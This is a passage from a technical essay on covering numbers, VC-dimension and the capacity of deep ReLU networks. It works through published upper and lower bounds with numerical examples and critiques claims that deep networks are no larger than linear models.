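| 20 | 46,501 | 123 | 5,719,623 |

From depth 10 to depth 20, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 2.2 and the total by a factor of 4.2.

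These numbers are large compared with typical sample sizes. In the union bound over a cover, the statistical term for the depth-3 network with m examples is about √(50,200/(2m)). With 10,000 examples this is 1.6, which is uninformative because the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 2.5 million examples, or about 800 per parameter.

### Is the cover wasteful?

The rounding cover might contain far more functions than necessary. Two networks with quite different weights can compute nearly the same function, and the lemma assumes the worst at every layer. Ou and Bölcskei rule out a waste that grows with the size of the network. For W and L of at least 60, they prove that

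ln N(ε, F) ≥ c W²L ln( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ),

which is the upper bound with a smaller constant. It holds in the average absolute difference over the cube, the smallest of the distances they consider, and therefore in the others too.

Ou and Bölcskei prove this with a packing of functions of a single input, since a network with d inputs can ignore the others by giving them zero weight. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal pieces and consider the functions that start at 0, are linear on each piece, and take one of K + 1 evenly spaced heights from 0 to E at each of the N later breakpoints.

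Two different functions of this kind agree up to some breakpoint and differ at the next one. Between these breakpoints, the gap grows linearly from 0 to at least E/K. The region between their graphs there is a triangle with an area of at least E/(2KN), so their average absolute difference is at least that. If K is E/(4εN), rounded up, any two of the functions are more than ε apart. There are at least K^N functions, so the logarithm of their number is at least N ln(E/(4εN)).

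The bound is good if the networks can realise such functions with both N and E large.

A single unit ρ(x − z) bends at one point, so if every unit in the network contributed one bend, the network would have only about WL breakpoints. Ou and colleagues obtain about W²L by making each unit bend in many places.

The construction splits the interval into u blocks, each with uv breakpoints. The first layer has 8u units whose outputs bend only near the edges of the blocks. Every later unit receives a weighted sum of these outputs, which is a straight line across the middle of each block. The weights determine the line's slope and where it crosses zero, and ρ creates a bend at the crossing. One unit therefore makes a bend in each of the u blocks, with a slope chosen separately for each block.

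Three such units combine into a "hat", which rises from 0 at one breakpoint to a peak at the next and returns to 0 at the one after. Each of the piecewise linear functions is a weighted sum of hats. The network adds up the hats over about 3v layers with about 18u units each, using some units to carry the first layer's outputs forward and others to keep a running total. The resulting function has u²v breakpoints, a number proportional to W²L.

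Reaching a large height between closely spaced bends requires steep lines, which need large weights. To keep all weights below 1, Ou and Bölcskei first build the functions at a tiny height, 1/(A(u²v)^10) for a constant A of at most 100,000. They use half of the depth for this and the other half to magnify the result.

To magnify a number, one layer copies it into ⌊W/2⌋ units, and each unit in the next layer adds up the copies. This multiplies the number by ⌊W/2⌋ even when every weight is 1. Since ρ sets negative numbers to zero, a second group of ⌊W/2⌋ units carries the number with its sign reversed, and the last layer subtracts one group from the other. With weights of size B, each additional layer multiplies the number by B⌊W/2⌋. Over about L/2 layers, this more than makes up for the tiny starting height, and ln E becomes of order L ln(WB). Together with N of order W²L, this gives the lower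 bound.

### How much the lower bound proves

The two bounds on entropy grow in the same way with W, L, B and 1/ε, but the constant is 30 in the upper bound and 1/92,160,000 in the lower one. Ou and Bölcskei chose these constants to keep the proof short and say they can be improved.

For W = L = 60, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the final lower bound is less than one bit. An earlier line of the proof gives about 770 bits for the same class, and the rounding cover takes about 78 million. The theorem therefore gives little information about the entropy of any particular network of moderate size, but it does rule out, for example, an entropy that grows only in proportion to L when W, B and ε are fixed.

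The functions in the packing also reach heights of about 10²⁹ at W = L = 60, and much of the entropy comes from differences between enormous outputs. Most of those differences would not affect a loss that stays between 0 and 1. Ou and Bölcskei use a different argument for networks with clipped outputs and unlimited weights.

The lower bound has a practical consequence for compressing networks. Suppose an engineer allows each weight to take only values from some finite set, spaced in any way, and wants every network in the class to have a counterpart within κ of it, where κ is below 1/8. If the set has q values, there are at most 2^(5W²L log₂ q) such networks, and they have to approximate a class whose entropy is of order W²L ln((W+1)^L B^L/κ). The factor W²L cancels. What remains is that log₂ q, the number of bits per weight, must be at least a constant times

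L log₂((W+1)B) + log₂(1/κ).

Rounding to evenly spaced values achieves this up to a constant factor. Choosing the values differently can't remove the dependence on depth if the guarantee has to hold for every network in the class.

### Sparse networks

In a sparse network, most weights are zero. Let s be the largest number of nonzero weights and biases allowed, with s at least as large as W and L. Ou and Bölcskei show that the upper bound then holds with min{s, W²L} in place of W²L:

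ln N(ε, F) ≤ C min{s, W²L} ln( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ).

A cover has to record the positions of the nonzero weights as well as their values, but the positions take relatively few bits. If at most 300 of the 3,151 parameters in the depth-3 network above are nonzero, their positions take at most 1,451 bits and their values take 300 × 23 = 6,900. The total of about 8,350 bits is less than an eighth of the 72,473 needed for the full network. Rounding towards zero is useful because it never turns a zero weight into a nonzero one.

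The lower bound for sparse networks has the same form, but W inside the logarithm becomes the smaller of W and √(s/L), rounded up. A fully connected network with about s/L weights in each layer has width about √(s/L). The bound also requires s to be at least a constant times d²L.

The two bounds can therefore differ by more than a constant factor, but only through the logarithm. With W = 1,000, L = 100 and a million nonzero weights, the lower bound contains a width of 100 where the upper bound contains 1,000. For B = 1, the logarithm in the lower bound is then about two thirds as large.

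### Weights with a fixed number of bits

The cover assumes that weights can be any real numbers between −B and B. Computers store them with finitely many bits. Ou and Bölcskei consider weights with a + 1 binary digits before the point and b after it, and show that the entropy is at most a constant times

W²L · min{ a + b, ln( (W+1)^L 2^(aL) / ε ) }.

A matching lower bound holds for ε below 1/100 if W and L are large enough and L(a + b) is at least a constant times ln W.

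The two expressions in the minimum apply at different accuracies. When ε is large, the grid of stored weights is finer than the cover needs, so the class is about as large as one with real weights. When ε is small, the cover would need more digits than the weights have, so it can include every network, and the entropy stops growing as ε shrinks.

The second case is the usual one for deep networks. At depth 20 and width 50, the rounding cover uses 123 bits per weight. If the network stores its weights as 32-bit numbers, each weight has at most 2³² possible values, so a cover that lists every such network takes 32 bits per weight. The entropy is then at most 1.5 million bits at every ε, compared with 5.7 million for the rounding cover.

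Using a fixed number of bits per weight removes one of the two ways in which depth enters the bound. The entropy is then at most proportional to the number of weights n, so doubling the depth at a fixed width only doubles the bound. The factor L ln((W+1)B) in the bound for real weights accounts for weight precision that an actual network of this depth does not have.

Depth can make up for some of the missing precision. Multiplying two binary fractions produces more digits after the point than either has, while adding them does not. Ou and colleagues show that if every weight has b digits after the point, the output of a network of depth L at x = 1 can have up to Lb, regardless of the network's width. They also show how to convert networks with precise weights into deeper ones with coarser weights that compute the same function.

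### Relabelling hidden units

The count above includes many duplicates. If two units in a hidden layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A hidden layer of 50 units can be ordered in 50! ways, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently.

Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, uses this to reduce the covering number. Any network can be rearranged so that the biases in each hidden layer are in decreasing order, so we only need to cover the parameter settings with sorted biases. These occupy a fraction 1/(d₁! d₂! ⋯) of the volume of all settings, where d₁, d₂, … are the widths of the hidden layers. Shen's bound on the covering number has the product of these factorials in its denominator. The argument works for any activation function, since it only relabels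 the units.

The reduction looks immense. For one hidden layer of 128 units, the factor is 128!, or about 10²¹⁵. Shen compares this with the number of atoms in the known universe, estimated in the paper to be at most 10⁸².

Generalisation bounds depend on the logarithm of the covering number, though, and there the effect is small. In the network with two hidden layers of 50 units, the factor is 50! × 50!, whose base-2 logarithm is 428, so it lowers the entropy of 72,473 bits by 0.6%. In general the saving is of order LW ln W, compared with W²L² ln W for the rounding cover at B = 1, so the relative saving shrinks like 1/(WL) as networks grow. Shen acknowledges that the improved bound still increases with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for heavily overparameterised networks.

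Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit also leaves the function unchanged, but Shen does not use this symmetry because it depends on the activation function. Using it would remove one free parameter per hidden unit, or 100 of the 3,151 in the same network.

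## Networks with unbounded weights: counting linear pieces

The rounding cover depends on the weight bound B. Without it, the grid of weight values is infinite, and no single rounding step is fine enough for every network, because the allowed error shrinks like 1/B^(L−1). Many theorems about ReLU networks don't bound the weights, and Ou and Bölcskei point out that the covering number of such a class is infinite. Even the lines x ↦ ax, with any slope a, include infinitely many functions more than ε apart.

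When weights are unbounded, two ReLU units can form a ramp that climbs from −1 to 1 over an interval as short as we like. Like the threshold classifiers described earlier, these ramps have no finite cover if distance means the largest difference over all inputs, even though their outputs stay between −1 and 1. Most of the differences between them vanish on a finite sample, so researchers instead count the patterns of outputs that a class can produce on a sample.

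### VC-dimension and pseudo-dimension

A real-valued function becomes a classifier if we label an input 1 when the output is positive and 0 otherwise. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them, and its VC-dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

The pseudo-dimension replaces the cut-off at zero with a separate threshold for each point. It is the largest k for which there are points x₁, …, x_k and thresholds y₁, …, y_k such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class lies above the thresholds at exactly the points in that subset. Setting every threshold to zero gives the VC-dimension, so the pseudo-dimension is at least as large.

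The linear functions w·x + b in d dimensions have pseudo-dimension d + 1, the same as the VC-dimension of half-spaces. For any d + 2 points xᵢ with thresholds yᵢ, the Radon argument gives numbers αᵢ with Σαᵢ = 0 and Σαᵢxᵢ = 0. For every linear function f, the sum Σαᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) therefore equals −Σαᵢyᵢ, which does not depend on f. We can flip the signs of all the αᵢ if necessary to make this sum at most zero. No linear function can then be above the thresholds at exactly the points with positive αᵢ, because that would make the sum positive.

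For neural networks, the VC-dimension and pseudo-dimension are nearly the same, but they can differ for a fixed architecture. The network aρ(wx + b) + c never both rises and falls, so it cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in order, and its VC-dimension is 2. With thresholds 0, 1 and 2 at the inputs 1, 2 and 3, it can produce all eight patterns, so its pseudo-dimension is at least 3. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) states that the two dimensions are equal for any fixed architecture, which is slightly too strong.

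The discrepancy does not harm the bounds. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) uses the standard trick of writing f(x) − y as the output of the same network with one extra input, y, and one extra weight. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most the VC-dimension of that slightly larger network.

### Splitting the parameters into cells

The upper bound comes from fixing m examples and letting the n parameters vary. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues extend the on-off patterns used earlier for shallow networks to many layers, using a lemma about polynomials that goes back to Warren. By this lemma, p polynomials of degree at most D in k variables, where k ≤ p, produce at most 2(2epD/k)^k different sign patterns as the variables range over all real values.

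In the first hidden layer, each unit's input to ρ at a given example is a linear function of that unit's weights and bias. The k₁ units and m examples give mk₁ such functions, whose signs split the parameter space into cells. Within one cell, each first-layer unit stays either on or off at a given example, so its output there is either zero or a fixed linear function of the parameters.

A unit in the second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so within a cell it receives a polynomial of degree 2. The signs of these polynomials split each cell into smaller cells. In layer i the polynomials have degree i and involve all the parameters up to that layer, whose number we call N_i. After the last hidden layer, the network's output at each example is a single polynomial of degree L on each cell, and the lemma bounds the number of labellings there too. Multiplying the counts gives

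number of labellings of m examples ≤ ∏ᵢ 2( 2em·i·kᵢ / Nᵢ )^(Nᵢ),

where i runs from 1 to L and kᵢ is the number of units in layer i.

If the class shatters v points, the left side is 2^v at m = v. The right side grows only like a power of v, so v cannot be too large. Solving for it gives

v ≤ L + (N₁ + … + N_L) log₂( 4eR log₂(2eR) ), with R = Σ i·kᵢ.

The sum N₁ + … + N_L is at most nL, so the VC-dimension is at most of order nL log n.

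The factor L comes from counting the same weights repeatedly. A weight in the first layer affects the polynomials in every layer, so it counts L times, while a weight in the last layer counts once. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues call the average number of times a weight is counted the effective depth. It is about half of L when all layers are the same size, and near 1 when most of the weights are close to the output.

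Step functions, which output only 0 or 1, remove this repetition. Within a cell their outputs are constant, so the input to each neuron in the next layer is a linear function of that layer's weights alone. Each weight therefore counts once, and the VC-dimension is of order n log n at any depth. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) shows how adding linear neurons to a step-function network restores the dependence on depth. These neurons can pass real numbers from layer to layer. With s of them, the VC-dimension is of order max{L²Ws, LW²} up to a logarithm, and s = W gives the ReLU rate.

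For the depth-3 network with 3,151 parameters, the counts Nᵢ are 550, 3,100 and 3,151. The bound on its VC-dimension is about 95,000, or 30 per parameter. At the same width, the bound grows from 2.2 million at depth 10 to 10.2 million at depth 20, a factor of 4.7, compared with 4.2 for the rounding cover.

Earlier upper bounds on the VC-dimension were weaker. Goldberg and Jerrum proved one of order n² in 1995. *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998) improved this to order n log n at fixed depth, but its bound for general depth L included an nL² term.

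### Hiding labels in the digits of a weight

A real network can reach a VC-dimension of order nL by storing many labels in a single weight and using the depth to read them out, a technique called bit extraction.

Suppose we want to give pq points arbitrary labels, each 0 or 1. We arrange the labels in a table with p rows and q columns. Each point has p coordinates that mark its row and q that mark its column, with a single 1 in each group and zeros elsewhere. We write the labels in row j as the binary digits of a number a_j between 0 and 1, and use a₁, …, a_p as weights in the first layer. The dot product of these weights with the row coordinates is then the number for the marked row.

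The rest of the network reads the digits. It finds the first r digits of a number by testing which of 2^r equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the number. Each test takes a few ReLU units with very steep slopes. Multiplying the number by 2^r and subtracting the digits already found leaves the remaining digits, and the next block of layers repeats the procedure. Finally, the column coordinates select the digit we want, because when x and y are each 0 or 1, ρ(x + y − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

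Earlier constructions read one digit at a time, while the one by Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues reads r at a time, using 5 layers per block. With p = 1,000 and q = 20, reading single digits gives a network of depth 103 with 1,642 parameters, and reading blocks of four gives depth 28 and 2,332 parameters. Either network can produce every labelling of the same 20,000 points, several times as many points as it has parameters. The tests use slopes of about 2^(q+2), or about 4 million here, so a small weight bound would rule out this version of the construction.

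Choosing r to be half of log₂(n/L), and q proportional to rL, makes pq of order nL log(n/L). Together the two bounds give

c·nL log(n/L) ≤ largest VC-dimension ≤ C·nL log n.

The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor unless L is nearly as large as n. But the lower bound holds for the best architecture with n parameters and L layers, and the construction puts most of its weights near the input. The bound doesn't imply that every network of that size has a VC-dimension that large.

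The construction also needs weights whose number of digits grows in proportion to depth. With 32-bit weights, a fixed architecture cannot shatter more than 32n points at any depth. At depth 20 and width 50, this limit is the 1.5 million given earlier, well below the 10.2 million from counting cells.

A large VC-dimension requires only one shattered set, and bit extraction uses a convenient one. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, ask how large a network must be to fit every data set of m points in the unit ball that lie at least δ apart. For a fixed input dimension and C possible labels, they build networks with W²L² log W of order m(ln(1/δ) + ln C), which encode both the inputs and the labels in the digits of their weights. When 1/δ and C are at most polynomial in m, depth therefore helps on arbitrary data about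 as much as the VC bound allows. But if δ is exponentially small in m, fitting every data set takes W²L of order m, so the network needs about as many parameters as points, and extra depth no longer reduces that number.

### From pseudo-dimension to covering numbers

A bound on the pseudo-dimension v bounds the covering number when the outputs lie in an interval of length M. We place at most M/ε thresholds across the interval, spaced ε apart. For each function in the class and each of the m examples, we record which thresholds the output exceeds. Two functions with the same record differ by less than ε at every example, so choosing one function for each record gives an ε-cover on the examples.

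A record is a pattern of yes-or-no answers on at most mM/ε pairs of an example and a threshold. The definition of pseudo-dimension says that no more than v such pairs can show every pattern. Sauer's lemma then limits the number of records, and for m ≥ v

ln N(ε, F) ≤ v ln( emM/(εv) ),

where distance is the largest difference on the sample.

This is a theorem from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook. *Approximation and Generalization Abilities of Score-based Neural Network Generative Models* (2025) quotes it but replaces m with the input dimension and measures distance by the largest difference over all inputs. That version cannot be right, because the steep ramps have a finite pseudo-dimension but no finite cover in that distance.

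For the depth-3 network with outputs capped between −1 and 1, a million examples and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 604,000. The rounding cover for the same network with B = 1 gave 50,200, so removing the weight limit makes the bound about twelve times larger. At this sample size, the statistical term in the union bound is 0.55, which is of little use, though not vacuous.

Ou and Bölcskei remove the dependence on m by using the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the pseudo-dimension in which functions must clear their thresholds by a fixed margin. They prove that for any distribution P on the inputs, and any ε below 1/2,

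ln N(ε, F) ≤ C W²L² ln(WL) ln(1/ε),

where F contains all ReLU networks of width W and depth L with capped outputs, and distance is the root-mean-square difference under P. The weights may be as large as we like. Since the bound holds for every P, it also holds on the sample itself, and Dudley's integral turns it into a generalisation gap of order √(W²L² ln(WL)/m). At B = 1 the rounding cover leads to nearly the same rate.

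The same method works for sparse networks. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) bounds the pseudo-dimension of a class of sparse ReLU networks and uses the result to bound the class's covering numbers.

### An activation function with unlimited capacity

The number of parameters alone cannot guarantee a finite VC-dimension. Maiorov and Pinkus showed in 1999 that, with a certain smooth, strictly increasing activation function taking values between 0 and 1, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function on the d-dimensional cube to any accuracy by changing only its weights. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) states the theorem with 6d + 3 units in the second hidden layer, each taking its input from 3d units in the first.

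Maiorov and Pinkus build their activation function from an infinite list of functions on an interval, chosen so that every continuous function on that interval is close to one of them. They join these functions end to end along the real line, so changing the weights selects a function from the list. This is enough for networks with one input. For several inputs, they use Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which builds any continuous function of d variables from sums and functions of one variable.

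Such a network can produce any labelling of any finite set of points, so its VC-dimension is infinite. UCSD's *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* derives this from a result of this kind. Even with capped outputs, the network could still match every pattern of random signs on a sample, so its Rademacher complexity would stay at 1 at any sample size.

*Realizing data features by deep nets* (Guo, Shi and Lin, 2019) cites this example as a reason that a theory of deep networks must bound the weights. This reasoning holds for activation functions in general, but the example does not apply to ReLU. A ReLU network of fixed size with one input has a limited number of linear pieces, whatever its weights, and each piece crosses zero at most once. It therefore cannot approximate a sine wave that crosses zero more times than the network can have pieces. *Elementary superexpressive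 activations* extends this argument to tanh, the standard sigmoid and most other activation functions in practical use. It also proves that networks of fixed size using sine and arcsine can approximate every continuous function, so even familiar functions can have the unlimited capacity of the Maiorov–Pinkus activation.

### Why exponentially many pieces add only a factor of depth

The maximum number of linear pieces is finite but can be very large. In an example from *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), four units form a zigzag, and feeding the zigzag into itself through L hidden layers produces 4^L pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that, for inputs of any dimension, the maximum can grow exponentially with depth, while for networks with one hidden layer it grows only polynomially with the number of units. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds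 on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) describes the count as a standard measure of expressive capacity.

With 20 hidden layers of four units, the zigzag network has 393 parameters and about 1.1 trillion pieces. The cell-counting bound on the VC-dimension of that architecture is only about 73,000. The positions of all the breaks between pieces depend on the same 393 parameters, so the pieces can't move independently, and changing one weight in an early layer shifts many breaks at once. To shatter a set of points, a class needs a different function for every labelling, and a single function gives only one labelling, however many pieces it has.

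Bit extraction shows how a number of pieces exponential in L becomes a factor of L in the capacity. To read the last binary digit of a q-digit number, a network must compute a function that switches between 0 and 1 about 2^q times as its input increases. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues prove that a network with one input has at most about (Cn/L)^L pieces, for some constant C, so q can be at most of order L log(n/L). Exponentially many pieces let the network read a number of digits proportional to its depth from each stored weight. With at most n weights, the total number of digits is at most of order nL log(n/L).

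Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that at random initialisation the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. In its experiments, the count stayed far below exponential after training.

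## Deep and linear models with the same number of parameters

The rounding cover and the cell-counting argument both give a deep network with n parameters and depth L an entropy of order nL times logarithms, while a linear class with n coefficients has an entropy of order n times a logarithm. Yet several papers by Shao-Bo Lin and co-authors conclude that a deep network is about as large as a shallow or linear model with the same number of parameters.

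A deep network may be able to represent useful functions that a linear model with the same number of parameters cannot, without needing more examples to keep the generalisation gap small. Whether this holds depends on the network's depth and on how large a factor one is willing to treat as logarithmic and ignore.

### Four versions of the claim

Lin (2018), in *Generalization and Expressivity for Deep Nets*, studied networks with two hidden layers that can detect whether an input lies in a small cube. Lin divided the d-dimensional input cube into q^d small cubes. The second hidden layer has one unit per small cube, and each unit takes its input from 2d first-layer units, two for each coordinate. The first-layer units are step functions, and the second-layer units have a smooth S-shaped activation. Each small cube requires 2d thresholds, 2d weights, a bias and an output weight, so the network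 has (4d + 2)q^d parameters.

Lin's bound on the metric entropy grows like (6d + 2)q^d ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks, which is less than 1.5 ln(1/ε) per parameter. Bounds for shallow networks with q^d units have the same form. Lin concludes that the extra layer essentially does not enlarge the covering number, as long as the limits on the weights do not grow exponentially with q.

Lin's bound holds for the average difference over any distribution of inputs, but not for the largest difference over all inputs, which is the distance Lin uses. The first-layer thresholds make the output jump, so under the largest difference no finite cover exists for small ε, as with the threshold classifiers described earlier. Under an average difference, 1/δ thresholds can be chosen so that every other threshold is within δ of one of them, and a grid covers the weights. This gives an entropy of at most (4d + 2)q^d times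 the logarithm of a polynomial in q, 1/ε and the weight limits.

Guo and colleagues extended the result to any depth and to most common activation functions. With depth counted in weight layers, their theorem is

ln N(ε, F) ≤ 3L²n ln(c₂BW) + n ln(1/ε),

where distance is the average absolute difference over the cube, and c₂ depends on the activation function and the input dimension. The number n counts free parameters, so a weight that the network reuses in several places counts once. They summarise the theorem as an entropy of order L²n ln(C₅B/ε) and compare it with n ln(C₄B/ε) for one hidden layer. Their conclusion is that, up to a logarithmic factor, depth does not essentially enlarge the class if the number of parameters stays the same and the depth is at most log n.

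The summary formula leaves out the width W, and Guo and colleagues say that C₅ does not depend on it. The lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei contradicts this. At a fixed depth of 60, with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, their bound grows like n ln W and the formula only like n, so the formula is too small for a wide enough network. In a fully connected network W is less than n, so the missing factor is at most ln n, which is within "up to a logarithmic factor". But a convolutional network reuses a few weights at many positions, so its width can exceed its number of free parameters.

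*Depth Selection for Deep ReLU Nets in Feature Extraction and Generalization* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2020) repeats the theorem and the condition on depth. It states the theorem for the largest difference over all inputs, although the proof it cites uses the average difference. The stronger version is still true for ReLU networks, because the rounding argument bounds the largest difference.

Han and colleagues also observe that depth affects capacity in much the same way as the number of parameters. The rounding bound is consistent with this. At B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the entropy bound is about 39 million bits for a network of depth 4 and width 500, which has a million parameters. For a network of depth 100 and width 28, which has only 78,400 parameters, it is 38 million bits.

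The paper on reinforcement learning by Lin and colleagues makes the comparison with linear models explicit. It places no limit on the weights and instead requires outputs between −M and M. The bound, in the average absolute difference on any sample, is

ln N(ε, F) ≤ C nL ln W ln(M/ε).

Lin and colleagues call this comparable with a linear model of n dimensions if L is not too large. They then apply it to a network with two hidden layers, about n parameters and a width of order n, and report an entropy of order n ln(1/ε). Their lemma gives n ln n ln(1/ε), so the reported entropy again omits the factor that comes from the width. This logarithm is not just a weakness of the proof, because at fixed depth the largest VC-dimension of a ReLU network with n parameters is of order n log n, while that of a linear class with n parameters is n.

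### Why the 2019 bound has L squared

The bound of Guo and colleagues contains L², whereas the rounding and cell-counting bounds contain L. The difference comes from how Guo and colleagues build the cover, although they attribute it to their bound applying to a wide range of activation functions and not only piecewise linear ones.

Guo and colleagues cover the network one layer at a time, starting from the output. To cover the outputs of layer k, they cover the layer's weights and the outputs of layer k − 1. The outputs of layer k − 1 can be of order (BW)^(k−1), and their size magnifies any error in the weights. An error in those outputs grows by a much smaller factor, at most BW². Guo and colleagues use the same tolerance for the weights and the previous layer's outputs, so at every layer the tolerance for the previous layer's outputs shrinks by a factor of order (BW)^k. By the first layer,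 the exponents 1, 2, 3 and so on have added up to about L²/2.

Rounding all the weights at once avoids this. The argument uses only two facts about ReLU: it does not magnify differences, and it does not make numbers larger. Guo and colleagues assume almost the same of their activation functions, namely that |σ(t) − σ(t′)| ≤ c₁|t − t′| and |σ(t)| ≤ c(|t| + 1). Repeating the induction with these constants, we find that the numbers and the errors each grow by at most a constant times BW per layer. The entropy is then at most of order

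nL ln(CBW) + n ln(1/ε)

for every activation function they consider, with C in place of their constants.

The difference is large even for small networks. For the depth-3 network with 3,151 parameters, at B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the 2019 theorem gives at least 340,000 even with the smallest possible c₂, while the rounding cover gives 50,200.

With a million parameters, "depth at most log n" allows a depth of about 14. A network of depth 14 and width 267 has about a million parameters, and the 2019 theorem bounds its entropy by about 4,700 bits per parameter. The bound with a single factor of L gives 116 bits per parameter. A linear model with weights between −1 and 1 needs about 23, so the theorem alone would allow the network's entropy to be about 200 times the linear model's.

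### The size of the weights

Guo and colleagues require weights that are at most polynomial in n. In the rounding bound, a weight limit of B adds log₂ B bits per parameter for each layer, so it adds only log₂ B bits per parameter for a linear model, which has one layer.

At ε = 0.1, a network of depth 100 and width 100 needs 669 bits per parameter when B = 1 and about 2,000 when B = W² = 10,000. The larger B triples the entropy but does not change how it grows with depth. When B = W^L, the network needs about 67,000 bits per parameter.

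Nagler (2026) draws the same distinction in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*. The entropy is of order W²L² ln W when the weights are bounded or polynomial in the width. Some published constructions of efficient networks use weights that grow exponentially with depth, which Nagler calculates raises the entropy to order W²L³ ln W. The limits on the weights alone can therefore change the capacity of an architecture by a factor of L.

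The alternative is to cap the outputs, but the steep ramps described earlier show that this works only with an average distance. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) uses this approach to bound the average entropy on a sample, and the bound is again of order nL up to logarithms.

### Features fixed in advance

The linear class in this comparison has n features that someone chose before seeing any data. A linear model with a million parameters needs either a million inputs or many features constructed from fewer inputs. For example, a quadratic function of 1,412 inputs has 998,991 coefficients.

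A neural network learns its features during training. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Component-based Sketching for Deep ReLU Nets*, describe the class of deep networks as an infinite union of linear spaces. Fixing all the weights before the last layer gives one of these spaces, with at most W + 1 coefficients, where W is the width. In a network of depth 4 and width 500, these coefficients make up 501 of the million parameters, and the rest determine which space it is.

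Choosing features has a cost even without a network. Suppose a linear model may pick any n features from a list of N. The number of possible choices is at most (eN/n)ⁿ, so with outputs between −M and M the entropy is at most

n ln(eN/n) + n ln(1 + 2M/ε).

When n is a million, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 4.4 bits per coefficient, and the first term adds another 21 if the list has a trillion features. The log covering number of a linear model whose features are chosen from the list using the data can therefore be several times that of a model with fixed features and the same n.

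Wang and colleagues instead fix the features of a deep network by hand. They build k features from small ReLU networks that multiply numbers or detect intervals, then train only the k output coefficients, which is a linear problem. They prove that the pseudo-dimension of the resulting class lies between k and a constant times k(ln k)³. Their lemma on vector spaces implies that it is exactly k if the features are linearly independent. They get the upper bound by treating the same functions as a deep network whose weights are free. In this architecture, depth of order log k therefore multiplies the pseudo-dimension by at most a constant times (ln k)³. That still allows a large increase, since (ln k)³ is about 2,600 when k is a million.

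### A million parameters

The table compares models with a million parameters at B = 1 and ε = 0.1. The bits per parameter are log₂((W+1)^L B^L/ε), the logarithm in Ou and Bölcskei's bounds without the constants in front. The first row is a linear model on a million inputs, each between 0 and 1. The fifth column gives the number of coefficients a linear model would need for the same total number of bits.

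| Depth L | Width W | Bits per parameter | Ratio to linear | Equivalent linear model | Lower bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 23 | 1 | 1 million | no |
| 4 | 500 | 39 | 1.7 | 1.6 million | no |
| 14 | 267 | 116 | 5 | 4.6 million | no |
| 100 | 100 | 669 | 29 | 24 million | yes |
| 10,000 | 10 | 34,598 | 1,490 | 1 billion | no |

The rounding cover needs slightly more bits than the table shows, by about log₂ L plus one or two per parameter. The bound on the generalisation gap depends on entropy divided by the number of examples, so the fourth column also shows how many times as many examples the network needs to get the same bound as the linear model.

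The entry for the linear model is close to its true entropy when the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their outputs. If two weight vectors give outputs that differ by at most ε everywhere on the cube, the absolute differences between their weights sum to at most 2ε. Comparing the volume of the set of such differences with that of the whole class gives at least 20.8 bits per coefficient.

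A linear model whose outputs are limited to between −1 and 1 is smaller, and needs between 3.3 and 4.4 bits per coefficient at this accuracy. Compared with this model, the depth-4 network looks about ten times as large instead of 1.7 times. However, the network in the table has no limit on its outputs, so the comparison with limited weights is fairer.

Equal numbers of hidden units would be a better basis for comparing networks than equal numbers of parameters, because the entropy is of order (WL)² ln W and WL is approximately the number of units. The networks in the table have about 2,000, 3,700, 10,000 and 100,000 units.

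### Comparing two upper bounds

The four papers compare an upper bound for deep networks with an upper bound for shallow or linear ones. Similar upper bounds do not show that the classes are of similar size, because either bound may be loose. Showing that a deep class is no larger than a linear one requires an upper bound for the deep class and a lower bound for the linear one. The volume argument provides the lower bound, so the papers' conclusion holds in this direction, up to the factors of L and the logarithms.

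Showing that the deep class is larger requires a lower bound for the network, which the depth-28 bit-extraction network described earlier provides. Extending its table of labels from a thousand rows of 20 points to a million rows adds 999,000 weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The larger network has 1,001,332 parameters and can label 20 million points in every possible way. A linear class with the same number of coefficients can do this for at most 1,001,332 points.

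This implies a difference in covering numbers too. If distance is the average absolute difference on the 20 million points and ε = 0.1, two labellings within ε of the same function disagree on at most a fifth of the points, so a ball of radius ε contains at most 2^(0.722 × 20,000,000) labellings. Covering all the labellings therefore takes at least 2^(5.5 million) balls, while covering a linear class with outputs between −1 and 1 takes at most 2^(4.4 million).

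This network nearly satisfies the conditions in the papers. Its depth is about 2 ln n, and its largest weights are about 4n. The papers' claim holds here only because it allows for logarithmic factors, and a factor of 20 in the VC-dimension counts as logarithmic when n is a million.

### What the matching lower bound settles

The lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei shows that a better cover cannot remove the factor L when W and L are at least 60. This was still open when the four papers appeared.

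With a million parameters, their theorem applies to depths from 60, where the width is 129, to about 278, where the width is 60. Only one row of the table falls in this range. For the networks of depth 4 and 14 and the network of width 10, the number of bits is an upper bound, and this theorem gives no matching lower bound.

Even in the row where the theorem applies, it does not prove that the network is larger than the linear model. Its constant is so small that the theorem guarantees only about 7 bits in total for the network of depth 100. The earlier line of the proof gives about 7,900 bits, while the linear model needs at least 20 million.

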